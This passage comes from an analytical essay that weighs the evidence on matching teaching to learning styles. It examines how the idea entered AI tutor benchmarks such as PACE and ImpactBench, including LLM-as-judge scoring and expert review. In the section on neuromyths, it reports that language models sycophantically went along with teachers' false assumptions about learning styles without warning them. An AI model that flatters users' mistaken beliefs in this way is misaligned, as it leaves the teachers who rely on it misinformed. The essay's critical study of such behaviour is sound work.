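| Hattie and O'Leary, correlations | Meta-analyses of style and achievement | r = 0.24 |

### Why the syntheses disagree

The largest numbers in the table come from studies that did not have to test matching. A correlation of 0.24 between style and achievement is equivalent to a d of about 0.5, roughly twelve times the average for tests of matching. But, as with field independence, such a correlation compares students with different styles rather than different lessons. Both experiments by Rogowsky and colleagues would produce such a correlation, because visual learners scored higher in either format, although neither found any benefit from matching.

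Hattie and O'Leary's explanation is that the correlational studies often confuse styles with learning strategies. Suppose a questionnaire gives students a high score on a "reflective style" if they stop to check whether they have understood a page. These students may well get better marks, because checking is useful. The sensible response would be to teach the other students to check too, but a teacher who believed styles were fixed would leave them alone.

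A similar problem affects Erdem and Kaf's estimate of 0.93. Their inclusion rule allowed experiments on teaching based on learning styles, which can compare a redesigned course with ordinary lessons, so any gain may come from the redesign rather than from matching. The 18 results also varied far more than chance would explain, so 0.93 is not a good guide to what any particular course would achieve.

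The disagreement between 0.31 and the estimates near zero is harder to explain, because Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger did require a comparison of matched with mismatched teaching. One reason is that this comparison can favour matching even when a single format is best for everyone. The pool includes a 2018 study by Rassaei of 62 adults learning English, who read passages in which they could call up definitions of new words as text or audio. Audio definitions produced better vocabulary scores for both auditory learners, by 1.9 to 2.6 standard deviations, and visual learners, by 1.2 to 1.5. Matching therefore helped auditory learners more than it harmed visual learners, and the eight comparisons average about +0.39 in favour of matching, although the results support giving everyone audio. Two other studies of language learners in the pool show the same pattern.

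The two teams also pooled largely different experiments. Aslaksen and Lorås finished their search in January 2018, and 14 of the 21 studies in the later pool appeared in 2018 or afterwards. The later average leaves out Massa and Mayer's experiments, which the earlier synthesis includes, because their article didn't report the statistics that Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger needed. It leaves out 11 other studies for the same reason. Four of these 12 studies had reported a crossover, so the exclusions didn't remove only unfavourable results. The confidence intervals from 2018 are wide enough to overlap with the one from 2024, and an average benefit of 0.3 is compatible with both syntheses.

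Peterson and Meissel's null result has a different weakness, the poor retest reliability of Riding's verbaliser-imager scale. The result is strong evidence against using Riding's test to plan lessons but only weak evidence against the matching hypothesis, because a more reliable test might still reveal an effect.

Study quality is poor throughout. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger applied the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government programme that grades education research, and only five of their 21 studies passed. Most of the others failed because they lacked information about the reliability of their outcome tests. Most of the studies with a crossover also failed, although the team found no significant relationship between quality and effect size across all 21 studies, a sample in which one would have been hard to detect.

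Publication bias could inflate the average if null results tend to go unpublished. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger looked for the usual sign, a surplus of small studies with large positive effects, and did not find it. This is somewhat reassuring, but only two of their 21 reports came from outside academic journals, and tests for publication bias work badly when results differ as much as these do. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects is about 0.88, nearly three times the average effect. If the true effects followed a normal distribution, matching would lower scores in more than a third of cases. Much of this spread probably comes from studies like Cuevas and Dawson's, in which one method was far better for both groups, so matching appeared to help one group greatly and badly harm the other.

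Hattie and O'Leary's d of 0.04 also has limits. Because it averages meta-analyses, it can count the same experiment several times, and it carries over any mistakes the original teams made. It fairly summarizes how little tests of matching have found, but it can't establish that the true effect is 0.04 rather than 0.2.

### The best case for matching

Defenders often appeal to experience. The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes tells of helping a man who said he preferred to work hands-on. Downes had him share his screen and gave him pointers as he did the task himself, and it was as if the man "could suddenly see". Downes asks whether this isn't a learning style. The man clearly learned something, and Downes taught well by listening to him about what wasn't working. But most people may learn a piece of software better by using it with someone on hand to correct them. The story would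 be evidence for matching only if it included a second person who learned the same task better from an explanation than from trying it. In a later comment on Hattie and O'Leary's paper, Downes (2025) welcomes their emphasis on strategies because it fits people's actual experience of learning, and their account does fit this story without invoking styles.

Defenders of matching have a better argument in the 2024 synthesis. Its average effect is 0.31, with a confidence interval that excludes zero. That is about as large as the average benefit of dividing a lesson into short segments (0.32) or cutting interesting but irrelevant details (0.33), both respectable recommendations in instructional design. Some individual studies also show the crossover. In a 2007 study by Kassaian, 66 university students learned some vocabulary by listening and some by looking. On tests in two different weeks, both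 auditory and visual learners did better with their own format, by between 0.64 and 0.80 standard deviations. The null results could simply reflect small samples, since the largest study in the pool had 183 students. To have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.31 with separate matched and mismatched groups, a study would need roughly 330 students with clear styles, and about twice as many to detect it in each of two style groups.

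The small samples are a good reason not to treat each null result as a refutation, but they also make the positive results less trustworthy. Among the studies with a crossover, the largest effects come from one with 13 language learners and another with 18 trainee pilots. With groups of six to nine people, very large differences can appear by chance.

The crossover count is also weaker evidence than it looks. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger counted a crossover whenever at least two style groups scored higher on average with matched teaching, whether or not the differences were statistically significant, and found this on 11 of 42 outcome measures. If matching had no effect, two groups would both do better with matched teaching by chance a quarter of the time, or on about 10 or 11 measures. But chance should produce the opposite result equally often, and at least two groups did worse with matched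 teaching on only four measures in their list of effects, so the results do lean towards matching. It is unclear how much weight this deserves, because one study supplied four of the 11 crossovers and Kassaian's supplied two more. The seven studies with crossovers share no obvious feature that a teacher could use to predict one.

Even a real advantage for matched students could come from their expectations rather than from the matching itself. In most of the experiments, students filled in a questionnaire about their preferences shortly before the lesson, and those who then received the other format may have expected to do badly. Moser and Zumbach tested this possibility in a 2015 conference paper by giving students a learning-styles assessment and then telling them false results. Students did better when the material matched the false label, but not when it matched their actual results.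 This is only one study, but it compares the two explanations directly, and its results favor expectation. If the result holds up, the benefit would come from telling students what kind of learners they are, whether or not the label is accurate.

Most of the experiments in the 2024 pool were short, so defenders can also argue that they missed a benefit that builds up over a school year. The evidence from longer periods is weak but not encouraging. Scientific American's *The Problem with "Learning Styles"* describes a study of students who had taken the VARK questionnaire. Nearly 70% did not study in the way their profile recommended, and those who did got no better results. The students chose their own methods, so the comparison could overstate or understate the effect of matching. The Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity that summarises research for schools, last updated its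 review of learning styles in October 2025. It found no studies that met its inclusion criteria and rated the security of the evidence "extremely low".

About 85% of the studies in the 2024 pool left out participants whose style was unclear, so the average effect of 0.31 standard deviations is for students with relatively clear labels. The inventories may still be too crude to find the people who would benefit from matching, as some critics object. Of the 107 fifth graders, 34 had relatively clear labels. If matching raised those students' scores by 0.31 standard deviations and did nothing for the rest, the average gain across all 107 would be about 0.1 standard deviations. Segmenting a lesson or cutting distractions, by contrast, requires no questionnaire and only one version of the material.

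### The verdict on matching

Experiments have not ruled out an effect of matching. The individual experiments are too small to do so, the confidence intervals around the pooled estimates include modest benefits, and the average effect in the most recent pool of direct comparisons is positive. Some people may learn more, with some material, when a tutor follows their preference.

After several decades of research, no one has shown the dependable crossover that the matching hypothesis requires, which is a poor record for a theory whose predicted result is so simple to describe. A positive average for matched students can't establish a crossover, as Rassaei's study illustrates. Most of the reported crossovers come from weak studies, and no one has identified the conditions under which they would recur.

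The benefits of matching are too small and inconsistent for a school or tutor to act on now. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger reached this conclusion despite finding a positive average effect, and recommended giving all students material in more than one form. A large experiment that found a crossover would be enough to reopen the question, if other teams could reproduce the result using the same inventory.

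Of the four claims behind a public-interest score, the claim that the behaviour helps people fails for the learning-style metric. The claim that the construct is real and measurable is also doubtful, because the inventories record preferences and have not identified who learns best from which kind of teaching. No one has shown that matching improves learning, so training a tutor to match more often can't be expected to improve it.

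## How learning styles entered AI tutoring and its evaluation

Educational software still uses learning styles, despite weak evidence for matching instruction to them. A program that adapts to students needs information about them, and a learning-style questionnaire provides some before they have done any work. *Adaptive Learning Mechanisms for Learning Management Systems* (Kucharski, Braun and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 approaches to adapting online courses, taken from papers published between 2003 and 2023. Several use a VARK or Felder-Silverman profile.

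Kucharski and colleagues distinguish programs that adapt to a trait of the learner, such as learning style, from programs that adapt to what the learner does, such as failing a test. People call both "personalisation", but a program that reviews common denominators after a student gets them wrong doesn't rely on a theory of learning styles, so evidence that it works is not evidence for matching teaching to a student's style.

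### Systems built around a style

In most of the documented cases, developers designed a system to take account of learning styles, but nobody scores it on whether it does. *Integrating Generative Artificial Intelligence with Learning Style Models* (Nawarathne, Haddela and Kodagoda, 2026) covers 41 studies of learning styles in AI-based and online education. Its tables list 16 that use Felder and Silverman's scheme, 12 that use VARK, 9 that use Kolb's scheme, and 4 that use Honey and Mumford's, which derives from Kolb's and sorts people into activists, reflectors, theorists and pragmatists.

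Many of these studies train a program to predict a student's learning style. If the program learns from questionnaire labels, it can at best reproduce them, so any doubt about what the labels mean also applies to its predictions. Other studies build systems that adapt lessons to the student. Adaptivo, a 2022 system, adjusts lessons to both learning style and knowledge level, so a student who did well with it might have benefited only from the adjustment for knowledge.

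Nawarathne and colleagues also propose AI tools for each style, such as an image generator that draws flowcharts for visual learners and synthetic speech for auditory learners. They acknowledge the criticism that learning styles lack robust evidence, but also write that aligning teaching with styles improves outcomes. They respond to the criticism by saying that AI can offer the same content in several formats at once and let students choose. That may be good advice, but it doesn't require identifying a student's style or matching teaching to it.

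### Simulated students

Some developers use language models to play students. In *Developing a Tutoring Dialog Dataset to Optimize LLMs for Educational Use*, Fateen and Mine (2024) had one model play both an English tutor and four students, whose profiles were supposed to represent different learning styles. They then trained a smaller model on the conversations. Basing the profiles on learning styles is also a design choice, and a fairly harmless one, because the profiles mainly add variety to the students. The tutor's instructions don't mention styles, and the ten teachers who rated the conversations judged qualities such as care and correctness.

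Simulated learning styles cause more trouble when the tutor is expected to adapt to them. According to *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026), studies that simulate learning styles and personalities generally don't check the simulations against real learners. A simulated student has a learning style because a researcher assigned it one, so when it says that an explanation matched to that style helped, it may only be following its assigned role.

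### A scored test

The clearest case of a scored test is in *One Size doesn't Fit All* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a maths tutor called PACE. The researchers wrote six student profiles based on characters from the children's television series *Recess*. GPT-4 read each profile and classified the child as sensory or intuitive, active or reflective, and sequential or global. It then wrote teaching guidelines to suit, and used them to teach a word problem to another instance of GPT-4 playing the child. The instructions for playing the child included being open to the teacher's encouragement. The researchers discarded conversations that left the child's problem unresolved, and trained PACE on 1,200 of the 1,410 they kept.

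Liu and colleagues first scored PACE on how closely its replies resembled those of the GPT-4 teacher. It averaged 34.6, compared with 32.7 for a version without the learning-style steps and 27.7 for the best of the other models. They take the drop from 34.6 to 32.7 as evidence that considering students' learning styles is important in education. But the GPT-4 teacher wrote the reference replies using the learning-style steps, so a model that skips those steps will resemble it less. The same drop could appear if GPT-4 had tailored its lessons to a trait with no bearing on learning, such as star sign.

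For the second score, GPT-4 ranked PACE and four other tutors on six criteria. Two of the criteria refer to learning styles. "Personalization" is whether a tutor considers the student's styles, and "Consistency" is whether its replies match them. PACE came first on all six. No children took part, so the study could not measure whether anyone learned more.

The personalization score also combines kinds of adaptation that may have different effects. In one example, the tutor changes a question about a traffic jam into one about a wrestling match for a girl who likes wrestling. Appealing to a child's interests might help her even if adapting to her supposed learning style does nothing, but the tutor gets credit for both under the same criterion.

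### Proposals for what to track

A Dutch project is developing a scorecard that would combine many benchmarks of AI for education. Its dashboard, first written in April 2026, lists support for "different learning styles" among the things models need to provide, alongside safety, reliability and alignment with the curriculum. This is still a proposal, and the phrase might only mean offering material in several forms. If the project turns it into a metric, someone will have to decide whether a tutor earns credit for offering every student a diagram or only for giving one to "visual learners".

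Teachers have proposed similar criteria. *Practitioner Voices Summit* (Demszky, Mah and Higgins, 2026) describes a two-day meeting in June 2025 at which 61 American maths educators wrote rubrics for judging AI tools. In one sample rubric, the high level for "Adaptability" describes use that fits students' "learning styles". One rubric can't show how common the criterion was. But Demszky and colleagues recommend that developers consult teachers through similar activities, and those who do may well pick up the belief in learning styles along with more useful advice.

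Learning styles can also enter a rubric that doesn't name them. *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (2025) includes a rubric that rewards adjusting the learning experience to the user's "interests, preferences and characteristics". A rater who believes in learning styles could reasonably count them among a student's characteristics.

### Whether students learned more or liked the text more

Two studies from 2024 tried tailoring GPT-4's teaching to learning styles. Weijers and colleagues prompted it according to Honey and Mumford's four styles. Nawarathne and colleagues describe this approach as giving activists games and interactive tasks, reflectors journal prompts, theorists conceptual explanations and pragmatists case studies. The preliminary finding was that GPT-4 could write responses suited to the different styles, although its answers varied and it tended to go along with the user.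 This finding does not show whether students would learn more from such responses or even like them more.

The other study, *Evaluating the capability of large language models to personalize science texts* (Vaccaro, Friday and Zaghi, 2024), measured what pupils liked. It involved 23 pupils aged 11 to 13 at one Connecticut middle school. Each pupil read four pairs of paragraphs and picked a favourite from each pair. The paragraphs in a pair covered the same content but represented opposite ends of one Felder-Silverman scale. Because everything was text, the study replaced "visual or verbal" with "imagery or no imagery". GPT-4 turned the four choices into a profile of the pupil's preferences.

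The pupils then chose twice between a generic text and a text that GPT-4 had rewritten. For 12 pupils, GPT-4 rewrote the text to match their profile, and they chose the rewritten text 15 times out of 24. For the other 11, it rewrote the text to match the opposite profile, and they chose the rewritten text 8 times out of 22. The difference between the groups was not significant at the usual .05 level (one-sided p = .059), and it could come partly from pupils disliking texts written against their preferences. Pupils choosing at random would pick the rewritten text at least 15 times out of 24 about 15% of the time.

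Finally, the pupils saw their own profile next to its opposite and chose the one that described them better. Of the 23 pupils, 14 picked their own, which is not significantly better than guessing, so the study gives only weak evidence that GPT-4 had found a preference the pupils would recognise. The study measured what pupils liked, and Vaccaro and colleagues state that they did not assess differences in learning.

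Newer models can probably write better tailored text, but evidence on whether students learn more from it is still missing. Later research has come closer. An eye-tracking experiment in doctoral research completed in 2026 compared explanations that fitted students' learning-style profiles with explanations that didn't. Students did not look at the solution for longer when the explanation fitted, but their eye movements and pupils suggested that they processed it with less effort. These results don't establish that they learned more.

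Larger trials of AI tutoring have mostly tested whether a tutor works, rather than whether matching instruction to a student's learning style helps. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) surveys experiments from 2023 to 2026, all of which compare students who had access to AI with students who did not. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a research synthesis, cites several controlled studies in which well-structured AI tutoring improved learning.

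The same research gives reasons not to treat liking a tutor as a substitute for learning from it. In one study from the synthesis, a tutoring system called Ruffle&Riley increased engagement but produced no significant short-term learning advantage over reading. Experiments in *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) found that students with access to a language model rated their learning about a third of a point higher on a five-point scale than their test gains could explain. A tutor that adapts to a student's favourite format could easily earn similarly inflated ratings.

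### Raters who share the belief

Belief in matching is very common among teachers. In a 2012 survey by Dekker and colleagues, 93% of British teachers and 96% of Dutch teachers agreed that people learn better when they receive information in their preferred learning style. Many teachers also act on this belief. Vocational lecturers surveyed for *From Co-Design to Metacognitive Laziness* (2025) reported regularly adjusting their teaching to different learning styles. Their answers ranged from 3 to 5 and averaged 3.95.

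General knowledge of the brain doesn't seem to protect teachers from such beliefs. Dekker and colleagues found that working teachers who knew more facts about the brain also accepted more myths about it, and later studies have replicated this. Studies of trainee teachers, however, tend to find that those who know more accept fewer myths.

Suppose a benchmark's designers ask three randomly chosen British teachers whether matching lessons to learning styles should count in a tutor's favour. If 93% of teachers believe in matching and answer accordingly, at least two of the three will say yes 98.6% of the time, and all three will 80% of the time. The designers would probably read this agreement as support for the metric. The Dutch scorecard project plans to start by asking the Dutch educational community what it cares about. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it would not reliably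 show whether matching works.

Language models might be better reviewers than teachers, because they have presumably read the criticism of learning styles. *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior* (Richter, Spitzer and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on 20 common myths about the brain and learning and 16 true statements. Two raters put each statement to each model seven times and asked whether it was correct. The models judged about 80% of all the statements correctly. They got 26% to 27% of the myths wrong, compared with the 40% to 60% that most studies report for teachers.

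The researchers then wrote practical questions that treated each myth as true. In the learning styles question, a teacher asks for ideas for teaching resources to raise the achievement of "my visual learners". A response counted as an error if it gave no hint that the assumption was wrong. The table gives the error rates for the 20 myths.

| How the researchers presented the myth | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Gemini |
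|---|---|---|---|
| As a statement to judge | 27% | 26% | 26% |
| Inside a practical question | 65% | 66% | 51% |
| With a request for scientific evidence | 56% | 64% | 36% |
| With a request to correct unsupported assumptions | 24% | 21% | 14% |

In *Can ChatGPT Catch Educational Neuromyths?*, Moeller and Spitzer (2025) attribute the errors to sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what the user seems to believe. A model might also leave a myth uncorrected because the teacher asked for resources rather than an opinion. Either way, the teacher gets no warning. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The rates are averages over all 20 myths, so the rate for learning styles alone could be higher or lower. Teachers did not answer the practical questions, so the study can't show whether they would have done better than the models.

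A judge's instructions can be based on a myth, just as a teacher's question can, although Richter and colleagues did not test models as judges. Liu and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider how well each tutor took account of the student's learning styles. A judge could follow that instruction perfectly while having the information to reject the theory behind it. Telling it to correct unsupported assumptions might produce a warning, but could also lead it to depart from the rubric. It seems safer to ask the model directly about the rubric's assumptions before any scoring begins. Someone also has to check the research, because the models Richter and colleagues tested still accepted about a quarter of the myths when asked directly.

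### If matching cost almost nothing

Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a teacher who personalises lessons by hand must spend a lot of time preparing several versions of the same material. A language model can produce them in seconds. Nawarathne and colleagues come close to arguing that this makes learning styles viable, contrasting doubts about the theory with the "flexible, multimodal, and real-time adaptation" that AI allows. A stronger argument would be that matching had a small positive average effect in the most recent pool of direct comparisons, and that even a small benefit would justify matching if it takes almost no time or effort.

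Lower costs do make matching easier to justify where it does no harm, since they remove much of the objection that sorting students and preparing two versions wastes money.

But matching can also lower marks, even when the materials are free. In the invented school without a crossover, matched students did better than mismatched ones but worse than if everyone had studied diagrams.

When materials are easy to produce, a tutor can also give every student both a diagram and a written explanation, which is the main alternative to matching. This requires no questionnaire and avoids the risk of a wrong label. Matching differs only in withholding one of the two, so its defenders would have to show that visual learners do better without the written explanation. This is possible, since extra material can distract, but the positive average doesn't show it.

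Matching has drawbacks even when the materials are free. A questionnaire takes only a few minutes, but the tutor then has to rely on its label. Inferring the style from conversation would save those minutes, but in the doctoral research from 2026, language models did this unevenly and often favoured the most common categories. A benchmark that gives credit for matching can rank a tutor that adapts its format above one that is better at finding out what a student has misunderstood. A school that relies on the ranking then gets a worse tutor.

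The low cost of AI tutoring is a better reason to test matching than to adopt it. A tutoring service could run the experiment that Pashler and colleagues described with far more students than earlier studies had. It would need roughly 660 students with clear styles to detect the average benefit in each of two style groups. If about a third of students have a clear style, as among the Pennsylvania fifth graders, the service would have to screen about 2,000.

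## How public-interest benchmarks choose the behaviours they reward

The matching hypothesis already appears in one scored test of AI tutors and in several proposals for other tests. Whether it could be included in a large public-interest benchmark depends on how the designers choose which behaviours to reward and what evidence they require before doing so.

### Why people want these benchmarks

Benchmarks influence what AI developers work on. Aspen Digital, a technology programme of the Aspen Institute, points out in *Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2025) that a high score on a popular benchmark makes research easier to publish and fund. Developers can also run benchmarks while building a model, whereas impact assessments can only be done once it is finished. But many popular benchmarks test feats such as passing the bar exam, which have little to do with what most people need. Aspen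 Digital wants communities to help design benchmarks for problems such as hunger.

Its staff chose hunger by comparing the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. They asked how much the public cares about each goal, how far behind schedule it is, whether AI could help, and how much work is already under way. Hunger was the top priority in a poll of 20,000 adults in 28 countries, yet only 3.6% of 13,592 AI projects related to the goals addressed it.

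Aspen Digital's *Feeding the Future* (2026) surveyed people who work on food security. Its questions deliberately left out technology so that respondents would describe what they need rather than what they think AI can do. 115 people ranked six broad challenges, and 98 compared 53 possible strategies by picking the best from random sets of four. Inclusive land governance, which gives communities a part in decisions about land, came first. Aspen Digital's *AI for Food Security Working Group* made it the focus of the project's benchmarks for 2026.

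Asking practitioners is a sensible way to find neglected problems. But picking a strategy also involves a prediction, in this case that inclusive land governance will reduce hunger more than the alternatives. The practitioners' votes are some evidence for that prediction, but they can't replace a comparison between places that have tried the strategy and places that haven't.

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, has proposed a benchmark called "Humanity's Best Exam". Frazier argues in *It's Time for Humanity's Best Exam for AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, that AI companies compete fiercely for leaderboard places, so a leaderboard for solving social problems would direct some of that effort to the public good and give the public something to read about besides AI's dangers. Many of Frazier's examples are outcomes rather than behaviours. In education, the challenge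 would be to write six-month learning plans that raise students' results by an average of two grade levels.

Under that rule, a tutor that matched its teaching to learning styles would earn credit only if its students learned more. But testing one model this way would take six months and many students, including a comparison group, and by then its developer might have replaced the model. A simulated conversation takes minutes, so designers have a strong reason to score behaviour instead.

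### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

Many designers have done little to check what their benchmarks measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. The designers of 21.7% of the benchmarks did not define what they were measuring, and nearly half of the definitions that others gave were open to dispute. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. Just over half (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity, which could be as little as a suggestion that the tasks captured users' intentions better than earlier ones.

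These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, coding errors alone are unlikely to explain gaps this large. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. The last column of the table describes how the designer of a learning-style metric could follow each one.

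| Recommendation | What it involves | How a learning-style metric could comply |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Give a precise definition, state its scope and measure its parts separately | Define matching and list the styles |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Control for other skills that affect the score, such as following a format | Ignore errors in the tutor's mathematics |
| Use a representative set of tasks | Sample from the whole range of tasks and check their quality | Vary the subject, age and style of the students |
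| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Document what came from earlier benchmarks and compare the results | Write new conversations |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some tasks secret and check whether models saw the others in training | Hold back some student profiles |
| Compare models statistically | Report sample sizes and uncertainty | Give a confidence interval for each tutor |
| Analyse errors | Study common failures and look for causes unrelated to the phenomenon | Find out why tutors miss a style |
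| Justify construct validity | Explain the choice of tasks, their relevance to real use and their limits | Point out that many teachers adapt lessons to styles |

The eight recommendations would improve almost any benchmark, but none requires evidence that the scored behaviour benefits anyone, so a designer could follow them all and still reward matching. That makes sense for most of the benchmarks in the review, which test capabilities such as reasoning or writing code. If a model is supposed to fix bugs and it does, nobody needs a further study to show that the bugs are gone. But when a benchmark scores a tutor for matching, any benefit to the student comes later and has to be measured separately.

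### How ImpactBench produces a score

ImpactBench grew out of a workshop at MIT in October 2025 that brought together 80 experts from more than 40 institutions. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, describe how it gets from a proposal to a score:

1. A contributor fills in a submission form, or the team adapts an existing benchmark to the same template. The current version draws on 26 source benchmarks. They include KORA, which covers risks to children, and HumaneBench, which tests whether chatbots put users' wellbeing first.
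2. A language model, Claude Opus 5, drafts metrics from each source, and researchers revise, merge or remove them. Of the 809 metrics that remain, 460 are positive, so a model passes by showing the behaviour. The other 349 are negative, so a model passes by avoiding it.
3. Another language model writes three situations for each metric, and each situation has a teenage and an adult version. In one example, a learner has to choose between a design course and a programming course.
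4. A language model playing the user talks to the model under test for up to six turns and tries to make it fail. The learner might demand a direct recommendation and, on the third turn, bring up an approaching enrolment deadline.
5. An LLM judge reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour is present. For the learner, it looks for an invitation to weigh up the two courses. If the model only writes a comparison of its own, that doesn't count.
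6. Software turns the judge's verdict into a pass or a fail, and the share of passes becomes the model's pass rate.

Ten models each had six conversations for each of 809 metrics, for a total of 48,540. They passed 68.7% of the time on positive metrics and 53.1% on negative ones. They did worst on learning and skill development, passing 45.9% of the time on positive metrics and 16.3% on negative ones.

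The judge isn't told whether a metric is positive or negative. This is good design because it keeps the judge's assessment of the behaviour from influencing the verdict. It also means that a judge familiar with the research on learning styles would have no opportunity to object to a metric that rewarded matching teaching to a student's learning style. Someone has to decide whether a behaviour is desirable before the judge scores it.

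A single bad metric would hardly change a model's overall score. It would account for 6 of about 2,760 conversations on positive metrics, so it could move the pass rate by at most 0.2 percentage points. But that is about the same as the gap between the two highest-scoring models, GPT-5.6 Terra at 75.1% and GPT-5.6 Luna at 74.9%. A bad metric would matter more in a small source benchmark, such as the one on emotional dependence, which has only three positive metrics.

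### Submitting a learning-style metric

Suppose a teacher submits the metric "the tutor identifies the student's learning style and presents the material to match it". MIT Media Lab's *Open Submission* requires contributors to define the construct, relate it to other constructs and justify it, then supply scenarios and scoring instructions.

The teacher can easily define the construct by citing the enormous literature on it, and can relate it to other constructs just as easily. Matching, for example, seems closely related to scaffolded learning, in which a tutor supports a student's own reasoning instead of supplying the answer.

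The submission could fail at the justification, where the teacher has to explain, with empirical citations, why the benchmark is relevant to human flourishing. But the teacher has studies to cite, including the meta-analyses by Erdem and Kaf and by Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger, which both reported positive average effects. A teacher who cited only these two would have met the requirement honestly.

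The guidance also accepts research showing that "human beings respond systematically to such behaviors". If people reliably preferred text matched to their learning style, that would count as a systematic response, even if nobody learned more from it.

The form has no field for contrary evidence, though a reviewer who looked would quickly find some. The Education Endowment Foundation tells schools that there is very limited evidence that any set of learning styles reliably identifies differences in pupils' needs, and that preferences change over time and between situations. According to MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, the team verifies every submission, but neither that account nor the paper describes a search for evidence against the contributor's theory.

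The teacher could easily complete the rest of the form. The scenario would be a student mentioning that she is a visual learner. For the scoring, the teacher would write a yes-or-no instruction for the judge, with one example of a tutor that switches to diagrams and one of a tutor that doesn't. Researchers later check whether each metric is clear, observable and faithful to its source. A metric that rewards matching teaching to learning styles would pass this check if its source recommends such matching.

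The same mistake could be introduced without a new submission. If the team adapted a tutoring benchmark that already gave credit for matching teaching to learning styles, checking that the adaptation was faithful to the original would preserve the error. MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans* documents software in which a language model can generate metrics from only a benchmark's name and description. A description that mentioned learning styles might be enough to produce a metric that rewards matching.

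Reviewers could therefore catch the metric before release only by checking its justification and looking beyond the teacher's citations. They probably would, because learning styles are notorious among psychologists and the Psychology of Technology Institute helps to run the project. A less famous theory with equally weak support would be more likely to pass review.

Unusual results can expose a faulty metric after testing. All ten models failed every one of 420 conversations on seven negative metrics about intruding on a user's planning, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to audit the rubric and the judgments before blaming the models. The learning-style metric's results would not look unusual, because some tutors would pass and others fail, as with a good metric. Anyone can inspect the published metrics and object to one, and the team can retire it. But the teacher cannot withdraw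 the learning-style metric, because contributors give up that right when they submit.

### What the expert reviewers checked

ImpactBench's designers checked both its scenarios and the judge that scores conversations. Ten experts from inside the project rated scenarios for 85 metrics and considered 75.9% of them good or very good tests. The experts agreed with 80.5% of the judge's verdicts, disagreed with 6.9% and were unsure about the rest. When the judge scored 240 conversations three times each, it gave the same verdict every time for 82.5% of them.

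A separate panel of 19 external experts reviewed 18 metrics from 11 of the source benchmarks. For each metric they read nine conversations, decided whether the model had passed, and assessed the metric itself. The judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.667:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.667

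This is respectable, but the review covered only 2.2% of the suite's metrics. Just four of the 18 had more than one reviewer per conversation, so only these four provide evidence on whether the experts agreed with one another. The table gives the share of reviewer pairs who chose the same verdict (pass, borderline or fail) and Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

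| Metric | Pairs in agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Provides a scaffolded learning approach | 44.4% | 0.121 |
| Encourages real-world social connection | 70.0% | 0.497 |
| Corrects false perceptions of intimacy | 73.3% | 0.521 |
| Suggests breaks or limits on conversation | 70.4% | 0.538 |

Each row is based on only nine conversations from an earlier set of models, so the exact values are uncertain. But the experts were barely better than chance on scaffolded learning, the only one of the four metrics that concerns teaching. Judging by their comments, this may be because they distinguished supporting a learner's reasoning from giving step-by-step instructions, but the definition did not clearly separate the two.

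The panel also made 33 assessments of whole metrics. The average relevance rating was 3.42 out of 4. The experts found the example conversations adequate in 20 assessments (60.6%), were unsure in ten and found them inadequate in three. In ten assessments, they recommended changing the metric's label. The team used these comments to refine its definitions and examples.

### What expert agreement can establish

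If experts and the judge interpret a conversation the same way, that is good evidence that the score measures the behaviour. Disagreement is useful too, because it can reveal a vague definition before anyone relies on the results. The panel's trouble with scaffolded learning is a reason to rewrite the metric, but it doesn't show that scaffolding is bad for students.

Raters can agree much more easily on whether a tutor switched to diagrams for a self-described visual learner than on whether it supported her reasoning. If designers kept only the metrics with the highest agreement, they might keep the one for matching a student's stated learning style and drop the one for scaffolding her reasoning, regardless of which behaviour helped students more.

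Ratings of relevance don't solve this problem. The panel considered whether each metric was relevant to the goals of its benchmark, but a behaviour can be relevant to a goal without helping to achieve it. Matching teaching to students' learning styles is relevant to the goal of teaching well even if it doesn't improve learning.

Designers could instead ask experts directly whether a behaviour helps people. The answer's reliability depends on where the experts' beliefs come from. If five reviewers each have a 70% chance of being right and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. But if all five learned the same theory from the same textbooks, they will be right or wrong together, and the majority will be no more reliable than any one of them. Teachers' belief in matching instruction to learning styles, which is nearly universal in some surveys, is an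 example of agreement that comes from a shared source.

Experience is a poor check on some beliefs, including the belief that matching lessons to learning styles helps students. A teacher who matches lessons to styles sees how the class does, but not how the same class would have done without matching. A cognitive psychologist who has read the experiments is a better source on this question, because the experiments include the missing comparison. Benchmark designers would learn more by asking reviewers which studies support a behaviour than by counting how many reviewers approve of it.

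Agreement matters more on questions of value. People can disagree about how much convenience a user should give up for independence, and no experiment will settle that. Some questions mix values with facts. For example, reviewers on the ImpactBench panel doubted whether a feeling of intimacy with an AI is always harmful. Research could show how such a feeling affects people's friendships and mood, but someone would still have to decide which effects count as harm.

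### Proxies and grades

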